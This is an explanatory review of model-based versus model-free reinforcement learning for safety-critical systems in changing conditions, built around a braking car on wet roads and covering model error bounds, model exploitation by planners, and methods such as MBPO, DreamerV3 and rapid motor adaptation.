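# Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Systems in Changing Conditions

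## The two ways of learning and the problem of change

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward over time. Engineers have applied it to games, robots, self-driving cars, power systems and medical treatment. Its methods fall into two families. Model-based methods learn how the environment responds to actions and use this to decide what to do, while model-free methods learn directly from experience which actions bring the most reward. If the environment stays the same and failures do no harm, the choice between them depends largely on data and computing. The choice is harder when a mistake can injure someone and when the agent has to work in conditions other than those it learned in, as when a car that learned to brake on dry roads eventually has to brake in the rain.

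### The Markov decision process

Both families start from the same mathematical description, the Markov decision process. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as having a set of states (the position of a vehicle, the condition of a patient) and a set of actions. The transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, which control engineers call the dynamics, give the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. A reward $r(s,a)$ scores each step, and a discount factor $\gamma$, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$, makes later rewards count for less.

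A policy $\pi$ is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. Its value function is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from a given starting state if it follows that policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^{2}\, r(s_2,a_2) + \dots \,\big], \qquad \text{starting from } s_0 = s$$

The agent looks roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that is 100 steps, or ten seconds for a car whose controls update ten times a second.

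An infinite sum is awkward to compute with. The Bellman equation, which Richard Bellman introduced in the 1950s, replaces it with a relation between one state and the next:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi,\; s' \sim P}\big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma V^{\pi}(s') \,\big]$$

In words, the value of a state is the reward for the next step plus the discounted value of the state that follows. If the dynamics and rewards are fully known, a computer can find the best policy by planning, without taking any real actions. It starts from any guess at the values and applies the equation repeatedly, each time assuming the best available action. Each pass reduces the largest error to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. In reinforcement learning, the agent does not know the dynamics and has to rely on data.

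The same $V^{\pi}$ appears on both sides of the Bellman equation, which is valid only if the environment is the same before and after the step. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that dynamics and rewards stay fixed. They also treat a version in which both vary from step to step within an episode, which the literature calls non-stationary. This label can be misleading because the sequence of variations repeats in every episode, so an agent can learn it by repetition. The harder case is an environment that changes over the agent's deployment, on no schedule the agent has seen.

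### What each kind of agent estimates and stores

A model-based agent uses its data to estimate the dynamics, in the simplest case by counting. If the agent has braked 50 times in some state and the car ended up in a particular next state 10 of those times, the estimated probability of that transition is 0.2. The agent stores these estimates as a dynamics model, which it can query without acting in the real environment. It then plans as if the estimates were correct.

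A model-free agent does not estimate the dynamics. Q-learning, the best-known example, stores one number for each pair of state and action, which estimates the total reward from taking that action and acting well afterwards. After each real step, the agent moves the number for the action it took towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. It does not need to store the experience that produced the number. This can take much less memory than storing a model. For 1,000 states and 10 actions, a full table of transition probabilities has 10 million entries, while the table of action values has 10,000. Following a convention in the theory literature, Chen and colleagues define an algorithm as model-free if it needs substantially less memory than the full model would take.

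*Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens et al., 2020) instead defines a model as reversible access to the dynamics, meaning that the agent can return to the same state as often as it likes and try a different action, which is impossible on a real road. Its definition of model-based reinforcement learning also requires the agent to store a general solution, such as a policy for all states. This excludes a controller that learns a model and makes a new plan at each moment, though most engineers would call that controller model-based. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller et al., 2026) lists planning at decision time among the standard forms of model-based reinforcement learning. This wider definition is more suitable for studying changing conditions, because much of the approach's benefit comes from replanning with a corrected model.

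Neither definition perfectly separates model-based from model-free methods. Many model-free agents train from a replay buffer, a store of past transitions, and Moerland and colleagues remark that this buffer amounts to a crude transition model. However, the buffer cannot predict the result of an action that nobody has tried.

### A simulator is not the agent's model

Most model-free agents for physical machines train in a simulator, an external program that stands in for the environment. They are still model-free because they use the simulator as a source of data. Chen and colleagues define a simulator as something that takes any state and action and returns a sample of the next state. They then analyse model-based and model-free learning in successive chapters, using the same simulator for both.

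The important difference is whether a system can still make predictions after training ends. Suppose a model-free agent drives a million simulated miles and engineers then install its policy in a car. The car carries the policy and perhaps a value function. If the road surface changes, nothing on board can compute how the change affects braking. Engineers have to update the simulator, retrain the agent and install the new policy. Other programs consult a simulator while choosing each action. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, uses the rules of the game to look ahead at every move, and Moerland and colleagues class it as model-based with a known model.

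Unlike real simulators, the theoretical simulator also draws its samples from the true dynamics. A driving simulator is built on its programmers' beliefs about tyres and pedestrians. A model-free agent trained in it inherits any errors in those beliefs and has no explicit model that an engineer could inspect or correct.

### What makes a system safety-critical for a learner

According to Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), safety changes the learning problem. A violation may be rare but catastrophic, it may be unacceptable even during training, and a smooth penalty may fail to represent it.

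Trial and error requires that the agent can recover from its errors. Some environments contain trap states, such as a car crash, from which no later action can recover. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) gives an example with two actions, one with unlimited upside and one with unlimited downside, where no learning method does better than guessing because nothing distinguishes the two. Safe exploration therefore requires designers to build something in beforehand, such as an explicit limit or a fallback action that is safe to take when in doubt. The schools disagree largely about what to build in.

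Failures are also too scarce to learn from. A neural network learns by estimating, from a batch of data, the direction in which to adjust its parameters. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, consider the case where only dangerous moments carry information about that direction and ordinary moments add only noise. Under the simplifying assumptions of their theorem, when one sample in a million is dangerous, the estimate from all the data has at least a million times the variance of an estimate that uses the dangerous samples alone. They report that the imbalance in driving perception is often more than a million to one, while existing rebalancing techniques usually handle less than a thousand to one. As a car becomes safer, it also produces fewer dangerous moments to learn from. The same scarcity slows testing, and they estimate that demonstrating safety on ordinary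 roads would take hundreds of millions of miles. When conditions change, some of the few near-misses on record will come from an environment that no longer exists.

Some limits should also hold however much reward an agent could gain by breaking them. Bista gives the example of a collision with a penalty of −100. An agent may still accept the collision if it expects enough reward elsewhere, if the penalty is on the wrong scale, or if its value estimates are poor in unfamiliar states. Suppose that squeezing through a gap in traffic saves time worth 2 points and carries a 1 per cent risk of collision. The expected penalty is only 1 point, so the agent takes the gap every time, and after a hundred gaps it has more likely than not hit something. The usual remedy is a safety constraint, which the agent must satisfy whatever the reward. Some constraints cap an average over time, which may be adequate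 for passenger discomfort. Others forbid certain states outright, which is closer to what people want for collisions.

*ROSARL* (2023) accepts that arbitrary penalties are a poor tool for safety, but argues for finding the right penalty rather than adding a separate constraint. It derives a penalty that minimises the probability of reaching unsafe states, and gives a model-free algorithm that estimates this penalty during learning. In continuous-control experiments, the method completed its tasks with less unsafe behaviour than the baselines. This answers the objection that penalties are guesswork, but the answer is weaker where the trials themselves do harm, because the agent acts while it is still estimating the penalty. The smallest achievable probability of harm may also be more than an operator can accept.

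### Kinds of change

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) classifies change by what changes, how the change unfolds and how much of it the agent can observe. All three matter when choosing a method.

Gradual drift occurs when, for example, brake pads wear or a battery ages. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) points out that much research on agents that learn continually has instead assumed a series of separate tasks with sudden switches between them. The paper studies dynamics that follow a hidden quantity, such as a noisy wave, so that conditions shift a little at every step. Abrupt permanent change occurs when, for example, a brake circuit fails or a mechanic fits different tyres.

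Rain is a recurring change, so an agent that discards what it learned in one storm must relearn it in the next. Drift can recur too, since a hidden quantity that moves like a wave passes through the same values more than once. Run and Ding describe how stored experience can therefore be useful, then misleading, then useful again.

Some changes affect only one region of the state space. Ice on a bridge changes braking only on the bridge, so an agent that responds by revising everything it has learned will overwrite much that was still correct.

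A change of goal differs from a change of dynamics. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) describes a robot that earns 10 points for touching a certain object. If touching the same object later brings a punishment, the right action has changed although the physics has not. The guide distinguishes this from the appearance of an unfamiliar object, which leaves earlier lessons intact. When only the goal changes, a dynamics model remains valid and the agent can plan again with the new reward. A model-free agent's stored values depend on both reward and dynamics, so they go out of date. A new safety constraint, such as a lower speed limit, has much the same effect as a new goal.

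### A vehicle that must brake in the rain

A vehicle approaches a stationary obstacle. The state is its speed and its distance from the obstacle, the action is to brake fully or to carry on, and failure is a collision. Under constant deceleration $a$, a vehicle at speed $v$ stops in a distance of $v^2/(2a)$. This example assumes a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared on a dry road, which rain halves to 4, and ignores reaction time and safety margins.

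| Speed | Stopping distance, dry | Stopping distance, rain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 6.25 m | 12.5 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 25 m | 50 m |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 56.25 m | 112.5 m |

The model-free car has stored the dry column, which gives the distance at which to brake for each speed. It has no record that these distances all depend on the same deceleration. On the first wet day it reaches the 25-metre mark at 20 m/s, brakes as usual, and hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s, with half its kinetic energy left. To correct the rule it needs experience of braking in the rain, and with a plain table it needs this at each speed separately. A neural network in place of the table would carry some of the correction over to neighbouring speeds, though it is hard to say in advance how far.

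The model-based car has stored the formula and an estimate of $a$. It brakes firmly once on the wet road, somewhere with room to spare, and measures its speed falling by 4 m/s in a second. It then replaces 8 with 4 and recomputes the whole column, including the entries for speeds at which it has never driven in the rain. This single measurement replaces many trials, and the car can make it without a near-collision.

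That advantage depends on having the right form of model. The formula assumes that deceleration is the same at every speed. Suppose the tyres begin to ride on a film of water at high speed, so that deceleration at 30 m/s is 2 m/s². The car has measured 4 m/s² at low speed, so it computes a stopping distance of 112.5 metres when it needs 225. It hits the obstacle at about 21 m/s, just as a car with a stale rule would. More low-speed measurements would only strengthen its estimate of 4 m/s². Schoellig and colleagues note that Bayesian linear regression, a standard way of fitting such a model together with a margin of error, gives margins that are too narrow if the assumed form is wrong.

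Adapting to a change also requires measurements that reveal it. A cautious car that never brakes harder than 3 metres per second squared will record the same data on a wet road as on a dry one, because both surfaces have enough grip for that braking. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) studies this situation as dormant drift, in which the old and changed systems produce statistically identical behaviour under the policy in use. Neither a model-based nor a model-free car could then detect the rain from its braking record. It would need to brake harder as a test or use another sensor, such as one that detects water on the windscreen.

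The model-free car could also handle changes in grip if its designers had trained it in a simulator across many levels of grip, with recent braking data or a rain sensor among its inputs. It would then have a rule for each combination of speed and grip, and could switch rules without relearning anything. This approach works for the conditions that the designers thought to simulate.

### Where the positions part

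Some researchers argue that a safety-critical agent should learn a dynamics model, because it can correct the model with little data and examine the consequences of an action before taking it. Others reply that a wrong model gives confident but incorrect predictions, and that a policy trained directly on enough varied experience does not need a model. Many control engineers prefer not to rely on either kind of learning for safety. They add a safety filter, which checks each action the agent proposes and replaces it if it would lead out of a set of safe states.

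The supporters of these positions disagree about how much real experience and computing each method needs, which old data to keep after a change, how well a trained agent carries over to new goals and conditions, and whether a regulator can approve a system that keeps learning after approval. They also disagree about how fast the environment can change before learning falls behind. Theorists study this question by setting a variation budget, which caps the total change, and measuring dynamic regret, the reward lost compared with the best policy for each moment.

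Model-based and model-free learning differ less in their safety guarantees than people often claim. In their comparison of methods, Schoellig and colleagues list no intrinsic safety guarantee for model-free learning. The guarantees they list for model-based learning come from additions such as safety filters and explicit constraints, so a learned model does not make an agent safe by itself. A safety filter also depends on a model, because it needs some description of the dynamics to predict where an action leads. On the wet road, a filter that assumed constant deceleration would have let the car brake too late.

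## The case for learning a model of the environment

Supporters of model-based learning argue that an agent has to make mistakes to learn, and that with a dynamics model it can make most of them in simulation, where nobody gets hurt. The agent can also use the model to predict the results of its actions before it acts, and engineers can test the model. In practice, these benefits depend on how accurate the model is and how many steps ahead the agent uses it to predict.

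### The loop

A model-based agent first acts in the real environment and records transitions, each made up of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. For the braking car, one transition might start at 20 m/s and 60 metres from the obstacle, with full braking as the action, and end a tenth of a second later at 19.2 m/s and 58 metres.

The agent then fits a dynamics model to these records. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, introduced a widely used method called model-based policy optimization, or MBPO. Its model is a neural network that outputs a mean and a variance for the next state and reward. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible:

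$$\max_{\theta} \sum_{(s,a,r,s')} \log p_{\theta}(s', r \mid s, a)$$

The variance describes noise in the environment, such as gusts of wind, but not the uncertainty that comes from having little data about a situation. To estimate that uncertainty, MBPO trains an ensemble, or group, of seven networks on different random resamples of the records. Their predictions tend to differ more where data is scarce.

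Next, the agent uses the model to choose its behaviour, either by planning or by training a policy on predicted trajectories (rollouts). It takes the chosen action in the real environment, adds the outcome to its records and refits the model. Refitting keeps the agent up to date when conditions change, although records from before the change slow the model's adaptation.

### Planning at the moment of decision

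The more direct way to use a model is model predictive control. At each step, the controller searches for the sequence of actions with the highest predicted reward over a limited number of future steps. It carries out only the first action, observes the new state and searches again. Replanning limits the damage from a bad prediction because every new plan starts from the system's actual state.

A controller of this kind ignores whatever happens after the last step of its plan. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, deal with this by adding a learned value function at the end. For a plan of $H$ steps, their algorithm looks for the actions that maximise

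$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^{h} R(z_h, a_h) + \gamma^{H} Q(z_H, a_H)\right]$$

Here $z$ is a latent state, a compact description that a neural network computes from the sensor readings. $R$ is the predicted reward for a step, and $Q$ is the predicted total reward from the end of the plan onwards. The planner draws many random action sequences, predicts the total reward for each, shifts its sampling towards the better ones and repeats. A learned policy supplies some of the candidates, and each search starts from the previous solution moved forward one step.

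### Training a policy on predicted experience

The alternative is to use the model during training and then act without planning. Sutton (1990) proposed this approach, under the name Dyna, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*. A Dyna agent learns by alternating between the real world and a learned model of it. In the version based on Q-learning, it applies the same update to predicted and real steps.

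*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents DreamerV3, a much larger system of the same type. DreamerV3 trains three neural networks together. The world model turns sensor readings into latent states and predicts the next latent state, the reward and whether the episode continues. Starting from states in the replay buffer, it generates trajectories of 16 steps. The actor, or policy, learns from these trajectories, and the critic, a value function, estimates the reward that comes after them.

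The critic estimates most of the return. DreamerV3 uses a discount factor of 0.997, so if rewards arrive evenly, about 95 per cent of the discounted total comes after the sixteenth step. TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 are therefore hybrids that predict the near future with a model and estimate the rest with a value function much like a model-free agent's.

### Four advantages for high-stakes use

Supporters first argue that a model reduces the amount of real experience an agent needs. From each real transition, a model-free agent learns about the value of one action, which depends on what the agent does next, while a model-based agent learns about the dynamics, which hold for every policy. MBPO generates 400 short rollouts for each real step and updates its policy up to 40 times per step. On a simulated four-legged robot, it needed 300,000 steps to reach the performance that SAC, a strong model-free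 method, reached in 3 million. Where each real step carries some risk of injury, a tenfold reduction in steps could bring a similar reduction in harm, provided that the steps are no more dangerous.

A model also remains valid when only the goal changes, so a planner can apply a new speed limit at its next decision. The hybrids keep only part of this benefit. TD-MPC2 evaluates the end of each plan with a value function that still reflects the old goal, and DreamerV3 has to retrain both its actor and its critic, though it can do much of this on predicted trajectories instead of on the road.

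The third advantage is that an agent can check the consequences of an action before taking it. A planner that predicts a collision can discard the plan while the car is still at a safe distance. If the model also supplies a reliable margin of error, the planner can account for uncertainty in its predictions. Schoellig and colleagues pair Gaussian processes, a statistical method that gives a range for each prediction, with a form of model predictive control that keeps the probability of breaking a constraint below a chosen level. They say model-free learning has no explicit model of its estimation errors. But an agent makes this check only if it plans when it acts. DreamerV3 has a dynamics model but selects actions from its actor without looking ahead, so it does not check their consequences first.

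Finally, engineers can compare a model's predictions with what happens. If a model predicts a stopping distance of 25 metres and the car takes 30, they know that the predicted stopping distance was 5 metres too short. They can also test a model-free agent's value estimates against actual returns, but a discrepancy does not reveal whether the brakes, the road or the policy caused it. Some models also let engineers see predictions as images. DreamerV3 can decode its latent states into images, and Hafner and colleagues show it predicting 45 video frames of a maze and of a walking robot from five initial frames. Hansen and colleagues left such a decoder out of TD-MPC2 because predicting raw observations far ahead is difficult and does not necessarily improve control. Engineers can check TD-MPC2's predicted rewards but cannot view its predictions as images.

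### How small errors accumulate

The main objection is that a learned model is always somewhat wrong. To predict many steps ahead, the model uses each prediction as the input for the next, so an error at one step affects all later steps.

A standard way to measure the error of a single step is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and reality give to any event. Suppose that this distance is at most 0.01 for every state and action, and that each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. After $t$ steps, the predicted probabilities of being in various states can be wrong by up to $0.01t$, and so can the expected reward at that step. Over 100 steps, the worst-case errors add up to

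$$0.01 \times (0 + 1 + 2 + \dots + 99) = 49.5$$

out of a possible 100. Over five steps, they add up to $0.01 \times (0+1+2+3+4) = 0.10$ out of 5. The total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a plan 20 times as long has a bound almost 500 times as large.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this sum overstates the problem, because it can count the same misplaced probability more than once. For a one-step error of $\delta$ and a horizon of $H$ steps, their tighter bound is

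$$H - \frac{1 - (1-\delta)^{H}}{\delta}$$

The table applies both bounds, with $\delta = 0.01$, to a car that updates its controls ten times a second. The middle rows are the car's stopping times from 30 m/s.

| Prediction | Steps | Simple bound | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a second | 5 | 0.10 | 0.099 |
| Full stop, dry road | 38 | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| Full stop, wet road | 75 | 27.8 | 22.1 |
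| Ten seconds | 100 | 49.5 | 36.6 |

Many real models do better than this, because their errors partly cancel or because the system tends to return to the same states. The worst case requires errors that all go in the same direction and lead to a state the system cannot leave. A crash fits that description. For example, a car might earn one point per step until it crashes, with a 1 per cent chance of crashing at each step. If its training data contains no crashes, its model may predict 100 points over 100 steps, while the true expectation is 63.4. The gap of 36.6 equals the tighter bound.

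### Why optimisation finds the errors

Planning amplifies the effect of model errors, because a search for the highest predicted reward favours actions whose reward the model overestimates. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 action sequences that are all truly worth 10 points, using a model whose errors are random, average zero and are typically about one point. The planner will choose the sequence with the highest prediction, which will be about 13 points, so the model will overestimate the chosen sequence by about three points even though it is unbiased across all the sequences.

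The braking car shows how this affects safety. A planner that minimises travel time will brake as late as its model allows. If the model overestimates dry-road deceleration by 10 per cent, a car at 20 m/s brakes 22.7 metres from the obstacle instead of the 25 it needs, and hits it at about 6 m/s. If the model underestimates deceleration by the same amount, the car stops almost 3 metres short of the obstacle.

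Researchers call this problem model exploitation. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes planners that assign high value to trajectories that would never succeed in the real environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as a reversal, in which one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. It proves that such reversals exist in any sufficiently rich set of policies unless the model ranks all policies exactly as the real environment does. This may not be surprising, since a model that ranks policies differently must misjudge some pair. The more useful finding is that reversals remain even if the set contains only nearly optimal policies, so they can affect skilled agents too.

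The existence of a reversal does not show that it matters. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) constructs a task in which an arbitrarily small model error reverses the ranking of two actions, and another in which the largest possible error changes nothing because the mistaken part of the model does not affect the reward. In the first task, however, the loss from choosing the wrong action shrinks along with the error. For high-stakes use, the important question is how large a reversal can become. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a limit from the one-step error $\delta$ and the agent's effective horizon, $N = 1/(1-\gamma)$. Solved for the size of the reversal, it is

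$$\varepsilon_{\max} = \frac{\delta N (N-1)}{1 + \delta (N-1)}$$

One policy can score higher than another in the model but lower in reality, but the two gaps cannot both exceed a limit that grows with the number of steps the agent looks ahead. With a one-step error of 0.01, a designer who can tolerate reversals of one point can let the agent look 11 steps ahead. Looking 100 steps ahead with the same model would mean tolerating reversals of about 50 points. The proof covers only finite sets of states and actions, and it requires a bound on the error in every state, including states the agent has never visited.

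### Short rollouts, ensembles and penalties

The most common response is to predict only a few steps at a time. MBPO draws a real state from its replay buffer, predicts a short way forward, then starts again from another real state. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) notes that the buffer supplies both the model's training data and the starting points for rollouts. Short rollouts therefore stay close to situations the model has data on. The paper's method also adapts its rollouts to estimates of where the model is accurate.

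The evidence for short rollouts is mostly experimental. The first guarantee that Janner and colleagues derived was so pessimistic that the best rollout length under it was zero, which means not using the model at all. They then measured how quickly the model's error grew as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data. The error grew more slowly when the model was trained on more data, and a revised bound that uses the measured error can justify short rollouts. On a simulated one-legged robot, single-step rollouts gave much of the benefit, gradually increasing the length from 1 to 15 steps worked best, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for effective learning. These experiments tested new policies in an unchanged environment, so they do not show how accurate a model is when the dynamics change.

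Short rollouts also make the agent rely on its value function for everything that happens after the rollout ends. A half-second rollout ends well before the car stops, which takes 3.75 seconds on a dry road and 7.5 seconds on a wet one. Whether the car brakes in time then depends on a stored value estimate, which goes out of date when conditions change, just as a model-free agent's does.

Ensembles help with model errors that come from limited data. MBPO picks one of its networks at random for each predicted step, so a policy cannot rely on the mistakes of any single network. But the networks share an architecture and training data, so they can all make the same mistake, especially after conditions change. If the car has driven only on dry roads and has no rain sensor, it cannot distinguish a wet road at 20 m/s and 25 metres from a state it has encountered thousands of times. All seven networks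 will predict that the car stops as it would on a dry road, with little disagreement. The mistake shows only once the car brakes hard, so designers also need to monitor prediction errors during operation.

A stricter option is to penalise uncertainty. MOReL, a method for learning from a fixed dataset, alters the model so that any highly uncertain transition leads to a state the agent cannot leave. The policy then learns to avoid such transitions, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* credits the method with strong guarantees on how far its policy can fall short of the best one. The penalty is only as good as the uncertainty estimate, so it would not help the car whose seven networks agree. It can also stop an agent from learning after a change, because it discourages the unfamiliar actions the agent may need to try to find out what now works. Two older algorithms, E³ and R-Max, instead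 steer the agent towards uncertain regions, which is efficient in a simulator but hard to justify on a public road.

### Weak models behind strong agents

Some experiments suggest that these precautions work. Janner and colleagues compared predicted and actual returns for a trained policy on the one-legged robot and found them highly correlated. In their other environments, the model tended to underestimate returns, which is safer than overestimating them. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports similarly small differences for a planner on a simulated swinging arm, and suggests that a short horizon and constant replanning are the likely reasons. Both comparisons, though, test a model with the policy trained alongside it.

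Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, trained five agents, including DreamerV3, on the video game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. They then froze each agent's model, trained a new policy entirely inside it with the agent's own learning method, and tested that policy in the real game.

| Agent | Original policy | New policy trained in the frozen model |
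|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Four of the five agents played Pong very well, but no new policy trained with an agent's model reached even an average score. Across 26 Atari games, the new policies also did worse than the originals in 22 to 26 games for each of the four agents tested. Lu and colleagues trained each original agent only once, so the individual scores are uncertain, but such large drops in all five agents are unlikely to be due to chance.

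The experiment also weakens the argument that engineers can check a learned model by inspecting its predictions. The predicted video looked consistent when the original policies controlled the game, but when an independent policy took over, the ball disappeared, reversed direction for no reason or bounced off nothing. An engineer who watched only the agent's own predictions would have missed these faults. Adding a training penalty for errors in the image region around the ball improved results for four of the five models, but the policies trained in them still scored far below 21. The penalty also requires designers to know in advance which objects matter and mark them in an image, which they can't do for a property such as grip on a wet road.

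Lu and colleagues suggest that the model may work less as a simulator than as a source of extra data close to the agent's current behaviour, constantly corrected by new real experience. When they froze the models partway through training and let the policies continue to learn, DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse but Simulus did not, so this explanation accounts for only part of the gap. If it holds for physical systems, an agent that performs well now may have a model that is unfit for planning under changed conditions, and correcting the model would take the kind of real experience it was meant to reduce the need for. Engineers can check for this weakness before deployment by freezing the model and running it with a policy that was not involved in its training.

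## The case for learning a policy directly

Researchers who favour model-free learning argue that an agent only has to choose the right action, which can be much easier than predicting what the environment will do. They would rather expose a policy to many conditions in advance than give it a model to correct afterwards. In UC Tech News' *New AI Strategy Enables Robots to Rapidly Adapt to Real-world Environments*, Jitendra Malik, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, says change is everywhere, so his group designed its walking robot on the assumption that its environment would be new from the first day. The machines that best support this position learned in simulators, so the case depends on how well a simulator represents the conditions a machine later meets.

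### Learning from rewards alone

Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, updates one stored number after each step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\Big]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the stored value moves toward the new estimate. Suppose the stored value of braking in some state is 50. On a wet road, braking earns a reward of 1 but leaves the car going faster than usual, in a state whose best action is worth only 40. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the new estimate is $1 + 0.99 \times 40 = 40.6$, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ the stored value falls from 50 to 49.06. The formula uses the next state that actually occurred instead of the transition probabilities.

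Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that these values converge to the correct ones if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. Their proof assumes a fixed environment. An agent with a shrinking learning rate responds more and more slowly to change, so designers often hold the rate constant. Even then, at $\alpha = 0.1$, an outdated estimate still has about a tenth of its weight after 22 updates to the same entry. Theorists have derived bounds on the reward that Q-learning loses while its estimates catch up.

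Q-learning has to compare every available action to find the best one. Schoellig and colleagues note that a famous version for Atari games chose among 4 to 18 actions, whereas a motor accepts a continuous range of commands. For control problems they recommend actor-critic methods, which adjust the policy itself. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is a neural network with parameters $\theta$ that gives the probability of each action. The probability of a whole trajectory $\tau$ combines the policy's choices with the environment's responses:

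$$p_\theta(\tau) = p(s_0)\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum in which only the policy's terms depend on $\theta$. Differentiating the sum with respect to $\theta$ therefore removes the dynamics terms, so the agent can estimate the direction of improvement from sampled trajectories alone.

Those estimates are noisy, because a good action may come before a run of bad luck. The critic, an estimate $V_w$ of the value function, reduces the noise by giving each step a standard of comparison. In a simple version, the agent computes the error

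$$\delta = r + \gamma V_w(s') - V_w(s)$$

and then adjusts the actor, which is the policy, and the critic:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha_\theta\, \delta\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha_w\, \delta\, \nabla_w V_w(s)$$

If a step goes better than the critic predicted, $\delta$ is positive and the actor becomes more likely to repeat the action. The racing drones described below use proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method that also limits how far each update can change the policy. After training, engineers can discard the critic and install only the actor.

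### From the simulator to the machine

Actor-critic methods need very little prior knowledge, but Schoellig and colleagues describe them as extremely data hungry. Newer model-free algorithms need less data, but engineers still usually train policies for physical machines in a simulator, where many copies of the machine can run at once and crash without harm. They have used this approach for walking robots, drones, and the magnetic coils of a tokamak, an experimental fusion reactor.

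A policy that trains in a single simulated world may fail in a real one that differs slightly. Domain randomisation is the standard precaution. During training, the simulator draws physical parameters $\xi$, such as mass and friction, from a distribution $p(\xi)$ that the designers choose. The policy then maximises its average return $J_\xi$ over the whole range:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\big[\, J_\xi(\pi_\theta) \,\big]$$

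A policy that cannot detect the current parameters must behave the same way under all of them. If the braking car were trained on decelerations from 4 to 8 metres per second squared and could not tell them apart, then at 20 m/s it would have to start braking 50 metres before its stopping point on every road, twice the distance it needs on a dry one. *Track Any Motions under Any Disturbances* (2025) likewise attributes the cautious behaviour of robots with such policies to their lack of information about current conditions. A good average score can also conceal failures in rare conditions. If one training run in a thousand has ice, a policy can fail every icy run and lose little of its score, unless the designers penalise those failures heavily.

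Rapid motor adaptation, or RMA, gives the policy a way to infer the conditions. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, developed it for a four-legged robot that weighs about 12 kilograms. In the first phase of training, the simulator supplies the true values of 17 environmental quantities $e_t$, including friction and payload. A network $\mu$ compresses them into eight numbers $z_t$, which the policy uses together with the robot's state $x_t$ and its previous action:

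$$z_t = \mu(e_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(x_t, a_{t-1}, z_t)$$

The real robot cannot measure those quantities directly. In the second phase, another network $\phi$ therefore learns to estimate $z_t$ from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second:

$$\hat z_t = \phi(x_{t-50:t-1},\, a_{t-50:t-1})$$

This is possible because the load and the ground affect how a leg's actual movement differs from its commanded movement. The simulator can compute the correct $z_t$, so $\phi$ can be trained by ordinary supervised learning. The training data comes from trajectories in which the robot walks using $\phi$'s own imperfect estimates, so it includes stumbles as well as smooth walking. On the real robot, $\phi$ updates its estimate 10 times a second, while the policy acts 100 times a second.

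Kumar and colleagues chose this design because they considered learning in the field too dangerous. Even three to five minutes of walking data may be impractical to collect if the robot keeps falling. With no real-world training, their robot walked on sand, mud and tall grass without a failure. It also got down steps on a hiking trail in 70 per cent of trials, although its training had included no stairs, vegetation or sinking ground. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) extends the idea to the robot's own body and estimates the body's parameters from short histories.

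Learning a policy directly suits a legged robot because every step gives the robot information about the ground. A car doesn't get comparable information about the road until it brakes, when it may be too late to adapt.

### What a finished policy offers

Supporters argue that a model-free agent has no learned model to be wrong. A planner can choose an action because its model overestimates the result, while a model-free agent learns from the rewards it received. But its value estimates can also be too high. The maximum in the Q-learning update favours actions whose values are overestimated by chance. Double Q-learning reduces this bias by using one estimate to choose an action and another to evaluate it. An agent that trains in a simulator still inherits the simulator's mistakes.

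A policy network is also fast because it performs the same modest number of calculations for each decision, whereas a planner has to predict and compare many possible futures. Schoellig and colleagues report that some control engineers train networks to imitate their planners because the networks run faster and in constant time. Predictable running time matters for safety because even a correct command is dangerous if it arrives late.

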